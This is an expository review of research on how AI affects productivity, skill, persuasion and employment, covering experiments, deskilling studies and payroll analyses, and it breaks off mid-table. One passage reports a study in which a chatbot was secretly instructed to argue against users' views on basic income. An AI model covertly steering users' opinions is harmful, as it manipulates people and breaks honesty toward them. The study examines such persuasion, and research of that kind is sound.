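The best-known field studies tested an earlier generation of tools, which suggested text and left the worker in charge. *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026) summarises the results of Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, who found that AI made customer-support agents 14% to 15% more productive on average and novices 34% more productive. Dell'Acqua and co-authors found a "jagged frontier" in consulting, where AI improved work on some tasks and worsened it on others. Both studies compared people working with AI to people working without it, so they don't show whether the AI would have done as well alone.

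Newer experiments use AI agents that can do parts of the job themselves. In *Collaborating with AI Agents*, Ju and Aral (2025) randomly assigned 2,234 people to work with either another person or an AI agent on advertisements for a think tank's annual report. The agent could chat, write text, and choose or generate images in a shared workspace, but only people could submit an advertisement.

People with the agent produced 50% more advertisements per worker, but one person with the agent still makes fewer than two people working together. If two people make ten advertisements between them, one person with the agent makes seven or eight, and the second person is free to do something else.

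Teams with an AI agent wrote better text, while teams of two people chose better images. Ju and Aral then ran the advertisements on the social network X, where users saw them nearly five million times. Advertisements from the two kinds of team performed about equally well overall. People with an agent edited the text themselves 73% less often and delegated more, and their advertisements resembled one another more. That similarity would be a drawback for a client who wants to test many different ideas.

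*Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which Alibaba let an AI agent deal with customers directly. It took place on the company's Taobao marketplace in August 2024 and covered 647 customer-service workers and 680,676 chats. Alibaba randomly assigned 302 of the workers to supervise the agent, which handled standard enquiries, and to deal with non-standard enquiries themselves. The other 345 handled all their chats without the agent.

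Standard chats became 16.8% shorter under the new arrangement. Customers were about as likely as before to come back with the same problem, but their ratings fell by 0.41 on a five-point scale. The results depended on whether and how a person took over. The following figures compare the agent's chats with similar chats that people handled alone.

| Course of the chat | Share of the agent's chats | Duration | Customers returning with the same problem | Rating |
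|---|---|---|---|---|
| An algorithm flagged a technical problem and a worker took over | 44.1% | 19.1% longer | No clear change | No clear change |
| An algorithm flagged an unhappy customer and a worker took over | 8.6% | 40.8% longer | 6 points more | 0.93 lower |
| A worker stepped in unprompted | 12.3% | 9.5% longer | 3.2 points fewer (weak evidence) | 0.52 lower |
| The agent finished alone | 35.0% | 64.6% shorter | No clear change | 0.86 lower |

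Workers could save chats in which the agent had failed technically, but not those in which it had annoyed the customer. In the latter, they sent fewer messages and offered fewer solutions than in other takeovers. Wang and colleagues think that the algorithm brought workers in too late, when the chat seemed beyond repair, and that earlier intervention keeps them engaged. Pay may also have contributed, because workers could earn a quality bonus on non-standard chats but were paid only by volume for standard ones.

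The advantage of stepping in early is less certain than it appears in the table, because the experiment randomised workers but not when they took over a chat. Chats fall in the second row because the customer was already unhappy, and matching on issue and customer history cannot fully correct for that.

Customers gave much lower ratings to the chats that the agent finished alone, but they were no more likely to contact the firm again. They seem to have disliked the way the agent talked to them more than the solution it offered. A firm would have needed both measures to see this, since ratings alone might have led it to conclude that the agent could not do the job.

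The supervisors could also give more attention to the non-standard chats, where their ratings rose by 0.09 points. As these chats made up 94% of the total, the service as a whole became 3.2% faster, with no clear change in quality. The people contributed mostly by handling chats that the agent did not, so the work was divided between chats rather than within them.

### Software and the disappearing control group

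In software, results range from large gains to losses. Developers using the coding assistant GitHub Copilot finished a task 56% faster in an early trial, and later field experiments found 26% more output on average. The research group METR then tested 16 experienced developers on 246 tasks from projects they had worked on for an average of five years, a design quoted in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*. Tasks took 19% longer with the AI tools of early 2025. People who know a large program well may lose more time explaining it to an AI than they save by using it.

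That result is out of date, but METR has struggled to replace it. METR (2026) began a second experiment in August 2025 and gathered more than 800 tasks from 57 developers. Developers who had taken part in the first study took 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more), and new recruits took 4% less (interval from 15% less to 9% more).

METR considers these estimates unreliable and probably too low, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to join. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they held back tasks they did not want to do without AI, and one completed none of the tasks for which AI was not allowed. The experiment therefore missed many of the cases where AI would have helped most. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made the problem worse. Developers who ran several agents at once also had trouble estimating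 how long each task had taken.

Their reluctance is evidence that they value the tools, but it is a poor measure of how much faster they work, since METR had earlier found developers' own estimates unreliable. Comparing developers with and without AI is also becoming less relevant to employers. As agents complete longer assignments, it is more useful to compare a developer using an agent with the agent alone, which METR's experiments did not do.

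### When the AI alone is stronger

A person who reviews a stronger AI improves its accuracy only if:

AI's errors × share the person corrects > AI's correct answers × share the person spoils

In the invented experiment, the person corrected three of the AI's ten errors (30%) but spoiled nearly 8% of its 90 correct answers. To do at least as well as the AI alone, they could have spoiled at most 3.3%. The same reviewer has to be much more careful when the AI is more accurate. If the AI gets 98 out of 100 answers right, the reviewer corrects an average of 0.6 errors and can spoil at most about 0.6% of the correct answers without making the overall result worse.

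Xu and colleagues ran into this limit with one set of factual questions. The AI was 98.3% accurate and groups of people 81.7%, so the researchers left the set out of their tests of combined answers. Even a perfect reviewer could have raised the AI's accuracy by only 1.7 percentage points.

However, people can still improve results when the AI is stronger than they are. In Riedl and Weidmann's data, GPT-4o did much better than the average person, but the human-AI pairs did better still. *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026) also reports synergy. In its experiment, a language model used the output of a conventional stock-control algorithm to advise a person, who made the final decision. Averaged over three scenarios, this arrangement scored about 10% higher than the better of two simpler ones, in which the algorithm was combined with only the person or only the language model.

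People may also remain useful because they make different mistakes from AI. Shi and colleagues found that always picking the better of a person's answer and an AI's would have been right on 78% to 79% of questions, compared with 75% when picking between two AI models. Adding a person could therefore help more than adding a second AI. But the study deliberately used tasks on which AI scored below 70%. People would have fewer errors to correct on ordinary tasks that AI already does well, and the leading models have improved since the study.

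Accuracy is also the wrong measure where some errors do far more harm than others. In the earlier example, each of the 100 cases could be a decision about whether a nursing-home resident needs a doctor. Of the AI's ten errors, two might be missed emergencies and eight needless calls to the doctor. The pair might make fourteen errors, of which one is a missed emergency and thirteen are needless calls. If a missed emergency does fifty times as much harm as a needless call, the AI's errors add up to 108 units of harm and the pair's to 63, so the pair is much safer despite being less accurate. Vaccaro and colleagues make the same point about radiology and bail decisions, but few experiments weigh errors this way. The argument also depends on the reviewer being good at catching rare, serious errors, which shouldn't be assumed, since some participants in *Looks Fine to Me* missed silent defects.

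Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that routinely testing AI alone against people steers developers towards replacing people. They want developers to test promising systems in teams with real users, and to measure the team's score, what the users learn and whether the users stay in control. Such tests are slower and more expensive than running a model on a fixed set of questions, so Kulveit and colleagues would reserve them for systems close to release and use simulated people for early trials. But simulated people are likely to show less fatigue and bias than real people, which might make human review look better than it is. Team tests could show developers where people still add something, though developers could also use the results to decide what to automate next.

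## Studies of skill and judgement after people rely on AI

Most experiments on people and AI end while participants still have access to the AI. They can show that a carer makes better decisions with good software, but not whether the carer could still make those decisions if the software failed a year later. To find out, researchers have to test people after taking the AI away.

### How help today can weaken ability tomorrow

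Suppose a nursing home installs software that flags residents who may be falling ill. The carers judge fewer cases themselves, so they get less practice. If they stop looking closely at residents the software has not flagged, they also stop noticing the illnesses it misses. If the home leaves routine assessments to the software, new carers lose the easy cases their older colleagues learned from. The home may not notice this for years, because the older colleagues can handle the hard cases until they retire.

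An experienced carer can lose a skill that a new carer may never acquire. *AI as Teammate* (2026), which deals with medical training, uses "deskilling" only for the loss of a skill someone once had. This loss is relatively easy to detect because earlier assessments record what the person could do, whereas someone who never learned the skill has no such record. Bringing back the missing practice may reverse the loss.

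The definition in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) covers both cases by comparing how well people decide after the AI is removed with how well they would have decided if they had never had it. In this invented example, the home tests two carers on 100 cases without AI.

| | Correct at the start | After a year with AI | After a year without AI | Effect of the AI |
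|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced carer | 80 | 70 | 80 | −10 |
| New carer | 40 | 50 | 70 | −20 |

The new carer improved during the year with AI, but would have improved three times as much without it. A manager who looked only at the two test scores would conclude that the software had been good training. Researchers cannot observe the same carer both with and without AI over the same year, so they need a comparison group. Random assignment is the best way to make the groups alike at the start.

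### Pupils and programmers

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024; published in *PNAS* in 2025) reports the best-known experiment of this kind, which involved nearly 1,000 pupils in about fifty classes at a Turkish high school. In each of four 90-minute mathematics sessions, a teacher explained a topic, the pupils practised, and they then took an exam without laptops, books or notes. The researchers randomly divided the classes into three groups for the practice period. One group used textbooks and notes. Another used GPT Base, which worked like ordinary ChatGPT. The third used GPT Tutor, which ran on the same model but was given the correct solutions and teachers' instructions to offer hints instead of answers.

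During practice, pupils with GPT Base scored 48% higher than the textbook group, and those with GPT Tutor scored 127% higher. In the exam, pupils who had practised with GPT Base scored 17% lower than the textbook group, while those who had practised with GPT Tutor scored about the same as that group. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) gives these exam differences as −0.19 and −0.01 standard deviations, so the harm from GPT Base was small by the usual conventions.

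*Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning* (Dolan, 2026) reports from chat logs that most pupils with GPT Base simply asked for the answer, which was right only 51% of the time. These pupils thought they had learned as much as the others, so they had no reason to study differently. GPT Tutor differed from GPT Base in both its hints and its correct solutions, so the experiment can't show which of them protected the pupils. If the hints mattered more, a more accurate model would not solve the problem, because pupils can copy a correct answer without learning from it.

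Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, found a similar effect among programmers. They recruited 52 engineers, most of them junior, who knew the programming language Python but not Trio, a library of ready-made code for programs that do several things at once. They randomly assigned some of the engineers an AI assistant, then had everyone build two features with Trio and take a quiz. The engineers with the assistant averaged 50% on the quiz, compared with 67% for those who coded by hand. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but that difference could be due to chance.

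The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code. Anthropic's account of the study, *How AI assistance impacts the formation of coding skills* (2026), suggests that the engineers without AI learned this skill by making more errors and fixing them. Results also varied with how people used the assistant. Twelve engineers who relied on it to write or debug their code averaged less than 40%, while another twelve who asked for explanations or used it only for conceptual questions averaged 65% or more. But the engineers chose their own approach, and the more curious ones may have both asked better questions and learned more.

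The engineer Goedecke objects that participants had no incentive to teach themselves Trio. The researchers told them about the quiz but encouraged them to work as fast as possible. The experiment is therefore a poor guide to what a motivated learner can do with AI, though many employers also reward speed. The researchers also tested people only minutes after the task, so the results don't show whether the gap would last.

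People may also do worse after losing AI because they give up sooner. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) reports a reading experiment with 168 people. On the last three problems, done without AI, people who had used it earlier solved 76%, while the control group solved 89%. They also skipped about 8% of these problems, more than the control group did. Skipping therefore explains at most about 8 points of the 13-point gap, and wrong answers explain the rest. Someone who skips a problem may still be able to solve it, so an employer might need to restore motivation as well as skill.

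*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) describes an experiment with logic puzzles in which people asked for AI help more often when it cost less. Those who asked did worse once the help ended. But people who are worse at puzzles probably ask for more help to begin with, so this comparison is weaker evidence of causation than the randomized comparisons in the other experiments.

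All of these effects appeared within hours. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) covers a longer period, using millions of maths exercises from a commercial learning platform over the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release. It compares problems that were more and less susceptible to AI, and work done with and without supervision, and finds that generative AI reduced both study time and the knowledge pupils gained. The data show ordinary behaviour, but AI use was not randomly assigned, so other differences between the problems may have contributed to the result.

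### Teaching tools that improve learning

AI can also improve people's abilities. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (Li, Bray and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of AI tools that instructors designed for their own courses, mostly in applied science and mathematics. The trial covered 7,200 students in 55 classes over three semesters. The instructors built practice tutors, coaches that answered questions with questions, and simulated clients for students to interview. The researchers randomly chose which classes would start using the tools at once and which would start a term later, then compared their results on exams taken without AI.

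Students in the classes with the new tools scored 0.32 standard deviations higher, or 0.26 when each class counted equally. That is a larger gain than most educational experiments achieve, but the second estimate has an interval from 0.02 to 0.51, so the true gain could be tiny. The instructors also had technical support and put work into redesigning their courses, which might have helped without any AI. Students in the delayed classes could presumably still use ordinary chatbots. If so, the trial compares the new tools with whatever students did on their own, which is more useful to a university that can't keep chatbots out than a comparison with no AI.

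Other tutoring experiments had similar results. In undergraduate physics, Kestin and colleagues found higher immediate learning gains with a purpose-built AI tutor than in active-learning classes, according to *On-Premises Multi-Course RAG Tutoring for Business Education* (2026). *StudentBench* (2026) randomly assigned people preparing for the GRE, an American graduate admissions test, to AI tutors, human tutors or no tutor. The AI and human tutors produced equivalent gains, although the equivalence test rules out only differences larger than a quarter of a standard deviation.

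The mixed results make sense if learning depends on whether the person or the AI does the thinking. An AI tutor that withholds the answer makes the student work it out, but an employee with a deadline has little reason to choose such a tool. Evidence that AI can teach well is therefore only limited evidence that employees will keep their skills in workplaces that buy AI to save time.

### Experienced doctors

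The students and programmers were learning something new. The most discussed evidence that experts can lose an existing skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can become cancer. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that in late 2021 introduced AI to highlight possible growths. The date of each examination then determined whether the AI was on or off.

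Budzyń and colleagues looked at 1,443 colonoscopies done without AI, from the three months before its introduction and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients before and 22.4% after, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5). All 19 doctors were experienced, with more than 2,000 colonoscopies each. The researchers suspect that doctors who get used to the AI become less motivated and less focused when it is off.

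A before-and-after comparison is weaker than a randomised one because anything else that changed at the same time could explain the result. In this case, Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. They performed 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, up from 795 in the first. The new patients may have had fewer adenomas, or busier doctors may have withdrawn the camera faster. The researchers could not check the second possibility because they had no data on withdrawal times. The decline remained after they adjusted for patients' age and sex.

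Other details make deskilling less certain. Five of the doctors, all women, account for about two-thirds of the decline. Their detection rate fell from an unusually high 37.5% to 22.4%, the same as the men's rate in the second period. An unusually high rate over three months will often fall afterwards by chance. Doctors also found no fewer advanced adenomas per patient. Even with the AI on, they found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients, a lower rate than before the AI was introduced, although chance could explain the difference. Lost skill might have reduced this rate too, but so could a change in the patients.

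A test of deskilling needs some doctors who never get the AI, but in this study every doctor worked both on days with it and on days without it. Choosing those days at random therefore shows how the AI affects an examination while it is in use, not whether it erodes doctors' skill over time. Researchers could, for instance, introduce the AI at randomly chosen centres first and measure how well all the doctors perform without it throughout the study.

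A longer study found no decline. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025) followed a Japanese hospital with AI in half of its examination rooms from 2021 to 2023, and compared 4,712 colonoscopies on similar patients. The study included 53 doctors, according to the *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026). In colonoscopies without AI, doctors who had started with high detection rates continued to improve, and those who had started with low rates stayed about the same.

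The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* calls this result reassuring, and it is for the strong performers. But the weaker ones might have improved if the hospital had never bought the AI, so their unchanged performance could hide a failure to learn, like that of the new carer in the example. The study cannot rule this out because it had no comparison group without the AI. It also excluded examinations by novices, who have the most to learn.

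### Influence on opinion

AI can also affect people's judgement by changing what they believe, even if it leaves their abilities intact. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, found that AI was more persuasive than professional canvassers and championship debaters in conversations set up for research, mainly because it could produce more information faster. After coaching, the experts could match an AI that had to write at human speed and length.

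People may also resist a machine's arguments less. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which an AI wrote every reply, but some participants believed they were chatting with a person. Those who knew it was an AI argued back less and changed their minds more. They saw little point in trying to persuade something with a fixed position. Arguing back is a way of checking what we are told, so doing less of it resembles over-reliance on AI advice.

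An opinion can change without getting worse. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, Simon (2026) distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them. If a chatbot's owner has secretly told it which side to take, its arguments are closer to manipulation, even if each one is sound.

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested that case with 3,160 American voters. Participants first spent four weeks getting used to the researchers' chatbot. For the next eight weeks, one randomly chosen group used a version that argued against their view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject fitted naturally into the conversation. The others used an ordinary chatbot, and some of them had a single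 openly persuasive conversation at the end.

Support for a monthly payment of $1,500 moved by 21 percentage points after the one open conversation. After eight weeks of covert argument, it moved by about 1 point, a change indistinguishable from zero. On a finer scale of attitudes, the open effect was 0.36 standard deviations and the covert effect was 0.034.

The covert version had few chances to argue, and 40% of its group never saw basic income mentioned, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics. This only partly explains its weak effect, since the estimated effect on people who did encounter the arguments was still only 0.068 standard deviations, perhaps because a passing mention is much weaker than a whole conversation. Timing also matters, because the researchers measured the open version's effect immediately. The covert effect was 0.099 standard deviations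 among people whose conversations gave an opening for the subject within a day of the final survey, though this group was not random.

Users who got the covert version rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and were less willing to keep using it, so a company that tried harder to persuade users would risk losing them. But Velez and colleagues restrained the chatbot and changed only its instructions, while a determined company could also train a model to persuade.

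The result applies best to general chatbots and subjects that users seldom raise. A health-care robot like those envisaged in Society 5.0 would have a reason to discuss its user's exercise and medicine every day, so its developer would not have to wait for the user to raise these subjects. The user might also have no other chatbot to switch to.

### Skills worth losing

Terziyan, Gryshko and colleagues (2025), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Destroy Future Industry?*, argue that people's cognitive skills are already declining as they rely on AI, and that people may become unnecessary in industrial decisions. Part of their evidence is that frequent AI users score lower on tests of critical thinking, but this could be because people who find critical thinking hard use AI more. The experiments support a narrower concern about particular skills that people stop practising or never practise.

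Some of those skills may be worth losing. Few people who carry a calculator regret being slower at mental arithmetic, and they can spend the time they once used to practise it on something else. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) also notes that there is little field evidence of deskilling by AI, while studies of earlier technologies provide a large body of evidence against it.

AI can benefit patients overall even if doctors who rely on it lose a lot of skill. Suppose doctors find adenomas in 28% of patients before they start using AI. Once they rely on it, they find adenomas in 34% of patients when it is on and 22% when it is off. If the AI is off for one patient in twenty, the average is 33.4%. The average would fall below the original 28% only if the AI were off for more than half of patients.

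This argument fails when the person has to check the AI's work for mistakes, which people don't need to do with a calculator. Suppose an AI gets 90 of 100 cases right, and a skilled reviewer corrects five of its errors and spoils two of its correct answers, for a total of 93. If the reviewer's skill fades and they correct only one error but still spoil two correct answers, the total falls to 89, which is worse than having no reviewer. The programmers in Shen and Tamkin's experiment fell furthest behind in finding errors, which is the skill needed to supervise AI-written code.

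The argument also fails when people have to take over from the AI. People get little practice when software handles the routine cases, and the unusual cases left to them are the hardest. An average such as 33.4% also does not show how failures cluster. If a faulty update shuts down the AI in every clinic on the same day, no clinic can send its patients to one where the AI still works, and doctors who have lost the skill will miss adenomas in all the clinics.

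An organisation can safely give up a skill only if the AI is reliable enough to work unsupervised and there is a backup that doesn't depend on that skill. Otherwise it has to pay staff to keep practising, even though the practice looks unproductive while the AI is working. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) proposes a study that would show how much practice is enough. Researchers would measure teams' expertise before the AI arrives, introduce it at random times, plant errors in the work, and track whether people can still find them without help. A nursing home could start more simply, by asking carers to assess a few residents each week before seeing the software's recommendations.

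## Employment, pay and AI use across whole economies

Employers who give beginners' tasks to AI may stop advertising jobs for beginners, who would then have fewer chances to learn skills at work. Workplace experiments would not detect this because they can't include people who were never hired. Payroll records, tax registers and job advertisements can show such a change across an economy, although they rarely record its cause.

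### Exposure, comparison groups and timing

Most researchers begin with exposure, an estimate of how much of an occupation's work AI could do or speed up. Eloundou and colleagues (2024) created the most widely used measure by rating the tasks in the O\*NET database on whether a large language model could at least halve the time they take. An occupation's score is the average of its task ratings, and is high for accountants and low for construction workers.

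Jobs with a high exposure score may or may not disappear, because the score doesn't depend on whether employers adopt AI or how demand responds. Suppose an office has ten accountants who spend 60% of their hours on tasks that AI could do in half the time. If the office never buys the software, nothing changes. If it does, the same work takes 30% fewer hours, so seven accountants could do it. The office might then let three go, or keep all ten if lower fees bring in about 43% more work.

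Researchers usually estimate AI's effect by subtracting the change in a less exposed group from the change in a more exposed one, a method called difference-in-differences. If employment falls by 5% in exposed occupations and grows by 3% in the rest, the estimate is −8 percentage points. This measures the effect of AI only if the two groups would otherwise have changed in the same way, which is hard to establish for the period around ChatGPT's release in November 2022. US interest rates had started to rise that March, technology firms' pandemic hiring boom was ending, and many offices had switched to remote work.

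### Young Americans in exposed jobs

*Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from ADP, which runs payrolls for US employers. The August 2026 revision follows the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026 and covers 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees each month.

The sample shows no sign of mass displacement. Employment rose by about 6% between November 2022 and June 2026, and by about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations. But among workers aged 22 to 25, it fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and grew by about 10% in the other three. Relative to where each group started, young workers' employment was about 19% lower in the exposed occupations than in the others, compared with 15% in the data for July 2025. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

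The 19% compares employment in exposed jobs with employment in the rest, so it does not measure how many jobs were lost. It would be the same if employment in exposed jobs had stayed at 100 while employment in the rest grew from 100 to 124.

Young people's employment in jobs exposed to AI weakened because firms hired fewer of them. Young workers left these jobs less often than before, and departures fell at least as much as in the least exposed jobs. Base pay hardly diverged between more and less exposed jobs, though the records exclude bonuses and shares. A government that tracked only redundancies and salaries would therefore have noticed very little.

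The difference between age groups is one reason to suspect that AI contributed to the decline. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI can replace codified knowledge, which people learn from courses and textbooks, more easily than tacit knowledge, which they learn through practice. Employment of young workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations also fell most, by about 19%, in the states that use Anthropic's AI model Claude most. But those states may also differ from the others in ways besides AI use.

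Before any adjustment, young people's employment in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI fell by 17.9 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth. The strongest rival explanation is education. In the following estimates, Brynjolfsson and colleagues also compare occupations that are alike in other respects.

| Adjustment | Estimated gap for ages 22 to 25 |
|---|---|
| None | −17.9 points |
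| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 points |
| Remote work | −15.2 points |
| Share of workers with a degree | −9.1 points |
| All three | −8.0 points |

The last figure has a standard error of 5.7 points, so the true gap could be zero. Graduates may have had a bad few years for other reasons, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic. But the adjustment may also remove part of AI's effect, since graduates do much of the work that AI does best. Among occupations with few graduates, those more exposed to AI still did worse, which suggests education is not the whole explanation.

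The two groups had also moved apart before ChatGPT. Exposed occupations gained about 13 points on the least exposed during the pandemic, then lost the whole gain by late 2022. They then fell a further 17 points over more than three years, which suggests that the decline was more than the end of a boom.

National data show a weaker pattern. In the American Community Survey, a large government household survey, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths was 2.2 points from 2022 to 2024, which could be due to chance. The gap in the ADP data was 13.2 points over a comparable period. The two sources agree closely on professional, information and financial services, and differ mainly on education, health and public administration. ADP's clients are also larger than the average employer, so some young people may have found work at small firms outside the sample. Applying the 19% figure to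 the whole United States would therefore be a mistake.

### Firms that advertise for AI specialists

Exposure shows which jobs AI could affect, but not which firms use it. In *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025) compare firms that have adopted generative AI with those that haven't. The May 2026 version uses LinkedIn résumés and job advertisements, and covers 65 million workers at more than 280,000 US firms between 2015 and 2025. They count a firm as an adopter if it has advertised for a "GenAI integrator", someone who builds generative AI into the firm's work or runs it. By March 2025, 10,433 firms had done so, making up less than 4% of the firms but about 16% of the jobs.

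Junior employment followed the same path at firms that adopted AI and firms that did not until the end of 2022. It then fell at the adopters, and after six quarters it was about 9% lower relative to the other firms. The trend in senior employment did not break. Comparing juniors with seniors at the same firm gives a similar figure, so a shock that hit everyone at a firm equally cannot explain the decline. Tasks that AI could do also became less common in the adopters' advertisements for junior jobs.

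As in the ADP data, the cause was slower hiring. Juniors at adopting firms became less likely to leave, but the fall in hiring was much larger.

The drop began within months of ChatGPT's release, when few firms could have automated much. Hosseini and Lichtinger suggest that firms cut back in anticipation, because it is easier not to hire someone than to dismiss them two years later. If those firms expected too much of AI, junior hiring could recover. The data are not sufficient to test this explanation, or to rule out that firms recruiting AI specialists were reorganising for other reasons and perhaps paying for them with money that would have gone to juniors.

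Comparisons between firms that adopt AI and firms that don't can also misjudge the effect on total hiring, because firms affect one another. Suppose an adopter and a non-adopter each used to hire ten beginners a year. If the adopter now hires nine and its rival hires eleven, the difference between them is two, although total hiring hasn't changed. If both firms expect AI to do the work and hire eight each, the difference is zero, although total hiring has fallen by four. Economists call this the "missing intercept" problem.

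### The Danish registers

In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) used data on both AI adoption and pay. In late 2024 they surveyed 25,000 Danish workers at 7,000 workplaces in eleven occupations highly exposed to AI, including accountants, software developers, office clerks and teachers. They linked the answers to official records of earnings and hours up to December 2024.

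Workers who used chatbots with their employer's encouragement earned about 9% more than workers who neither used them nor were encouraged to, but they already earned more before ChatGPT existed. Their earnings grew no faster after its release, and Humlum and Vestergaard rule out an average effect larger than 2% in either direction. The result was the same for daily users and for those who reported saving more than an hour a day. Total hours at workplaces that encouraged chatbots did not change detectably either.

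Work did change in ways that the registers do not record. Among chatbot users, 85% said they spent the time they saved on other tasks. About 17% of users at workplaces with active AI programmes reported entirely new tasks, such as checking the AI's output or writing rules for its use, compared with 8% where the employer did nothing. This is some evidence of the reinstatement effect, although pay did not grow faster for workers who took on new tasks.

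Chatbot users were also more likely to switch occupations. The earnings of those who switched grew 12 percentage points faster than those of other employed Danes, but these users were too few to raise the average. This comparison does not establish that chatbots caused the faster growth, because people often change occupation for better pay.

Early-career jobs also declined in Denmark in several exposed occupations, including software development and customer support. Across the exposed occupations, young workers' share of employment fell by about 0.6 percentage points from around 8%. Humlum and Vestergaard found no larger decline at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use, and could rule out a difference of more than a third of a percentage point. Since about 43% of workplaces encouraged it, even a difference that large would explain about 0.14 points of the decline (0.43 × 0.33), less than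 a quarter of it.

### What could reconcile the results

| Study | Comparison | End of data | Result for beginners | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | More and less exposed US occupations | June 2026 | 19% gap in employment | Adjusting for education halves a similar estimate |
| Hosseini and Lichtinger | US firms that did and did not advertise for AI specialists | Early 2025 | About 9% lower employment after six quarters | Adopters may have been reorganising anyway |
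| Humlum and Vestergaard | Danish workplaces that did and did not encourage chatbots | December 2024 | No detectable difference | Would miss cuts that both kinds of workplace made |

All three studies find fewer beginners in work exposed to AI, but they differ mainly on the cause. The Danish result is evidence against the claim that firms' own use of chatbots caused the decline.

Some of the apparent conflict comes from averaging over age groups. In the ADP data, workers aged 22 to 25 are less than 10% of the sample, and about 57% of them were in the two most exposed fifths of occupations. A 19% shortfall among these exposed young workers is therefore about 1% of total employment. An effect of that size could easily fall within the 2% that Humlum and Vestergaard cannot rule out for all workers, though their result for early-career jobs is harder to reconcile with the American results.

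The studies also define "adoption" differently. A Danish employer counted as an adopter if it encouraged staff to use a chatbot, while an American one counted only if it recruited someone to build AI into its operations. Even at Danish workplaces that combined encouragement with training and their own chatbots, only 28% of workers used the tools daily. Such light use may save some time without changing how many people a firm needs.

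The Danish records stop before AI agents became common, so records for 2025 and 2026 would be a much better test of current AI. In the ADP data, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths has grown from about 13 points in the comparison ending in 2024 to about 20 points by mid-2026. The difference between countries probably matters less than the difference in dates, since Danish employers can hire and fire almost as easily as American ones.

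Humlum and Vestergaard suggest that the wider economy, or firms freezing hiring in anticipation of AI, could explain the Danish decline. Firms that had not adopted AI could also freeze hiring, in which case comparing adopters with non-adopters would miss the effect. The American evidence suggests that interest rates played a small role. Construction, for example, is very sensitive to interest rates but has low exposure to AI. Hosseini and Lichtinger also found no sign that juniors at adopting firms react more strongly than others to unexpected changes in monetary policy. However, Brynjolfsson and colleagues measure sensitivity to interest rates from events before 2020, mostly in industries that make goods, so they may understate how much the 2022 rate rises affected office work.

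Researchers disagree about how much remote work explains the link between AI exposure and junior hiring. New staff may learn less from colleagues they rarely meet, which would make them less attractive to hire with or without AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues discuss research based on online professional profiles in which remote work accounts for much of the link. When they repeated that analysis with payroll data, the link with AI remained.

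The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a British study in which firms with high AI exposure slowed their hiring, particularly for junior posts. It also describes changes in freelance work, where clients can react quickly because they have no staff to dismiss. On one platform, writing jobs fell by 2% within four months of ChatGPT's release, and writers' monthly earnings fell by 5.2%. Other research, however, found that demand for machine-learning programmers rose by 24%. Brynjolfsson and colleagues report that Tucker, at the US Census Bureau, found a similar pattern by age and industry in government records, again with signs that it began before ChatGPT.

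### Reports from employers in late 2026

Interviews with employers can explain hiring decisions that payroll data only record. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (November 2026) is based on interviews at 58 companies that use Claude. Neely (2026) reports in *AI's job impact is showing up in the hiring plan* that two-thirds of these companies said they were hiring less because of AI, and only two described someone losing a job because the company had eliminated the position. Most of the hiring reductions were at companies that planned to grow with fewer new recruits than such growth would once have required. About a third came from not replacing people who resigned.

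One company cut its planned hiring of document reviewers by more than 90% after it introduced an AI agent to check documents against its approval rules. Those jobs would not appear in redundancy records because nobody had held them.

The interviews support the finding that AI affects hiring first, but they can't show how common this is. Anthropic chose the interviewees from its own customers, who probably use AI more than most firms. Managers may also prefer to attribute a hiring freeze to AI even if weak sales would have led to it anyway.

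Similarly, *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports from the company's staff records that junior positions have become a smaller share of its technical hiring. By August 2026, interactive AI agents worked six hours for every hour that employees worked. Even non-technical staff would have needed half their week to read everything their agents produced, so employees built tools to monitor the agents instead. Hiring managers put more weight on autonomy and judgement and less on technical knowledge. An AI company is an extreme case, but its experience shows how demand for beginners could fall while output per person rises.

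### What usage records show

AI companies can see how people divide work with their models, and Anthropic publishes data on this in its Economic Index. The March 2026 report sorts conversations into five types under two headings (Anthropic, 2026).

| Heading | Type | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Automation | Directive | The user asks for a translation and takes the result |
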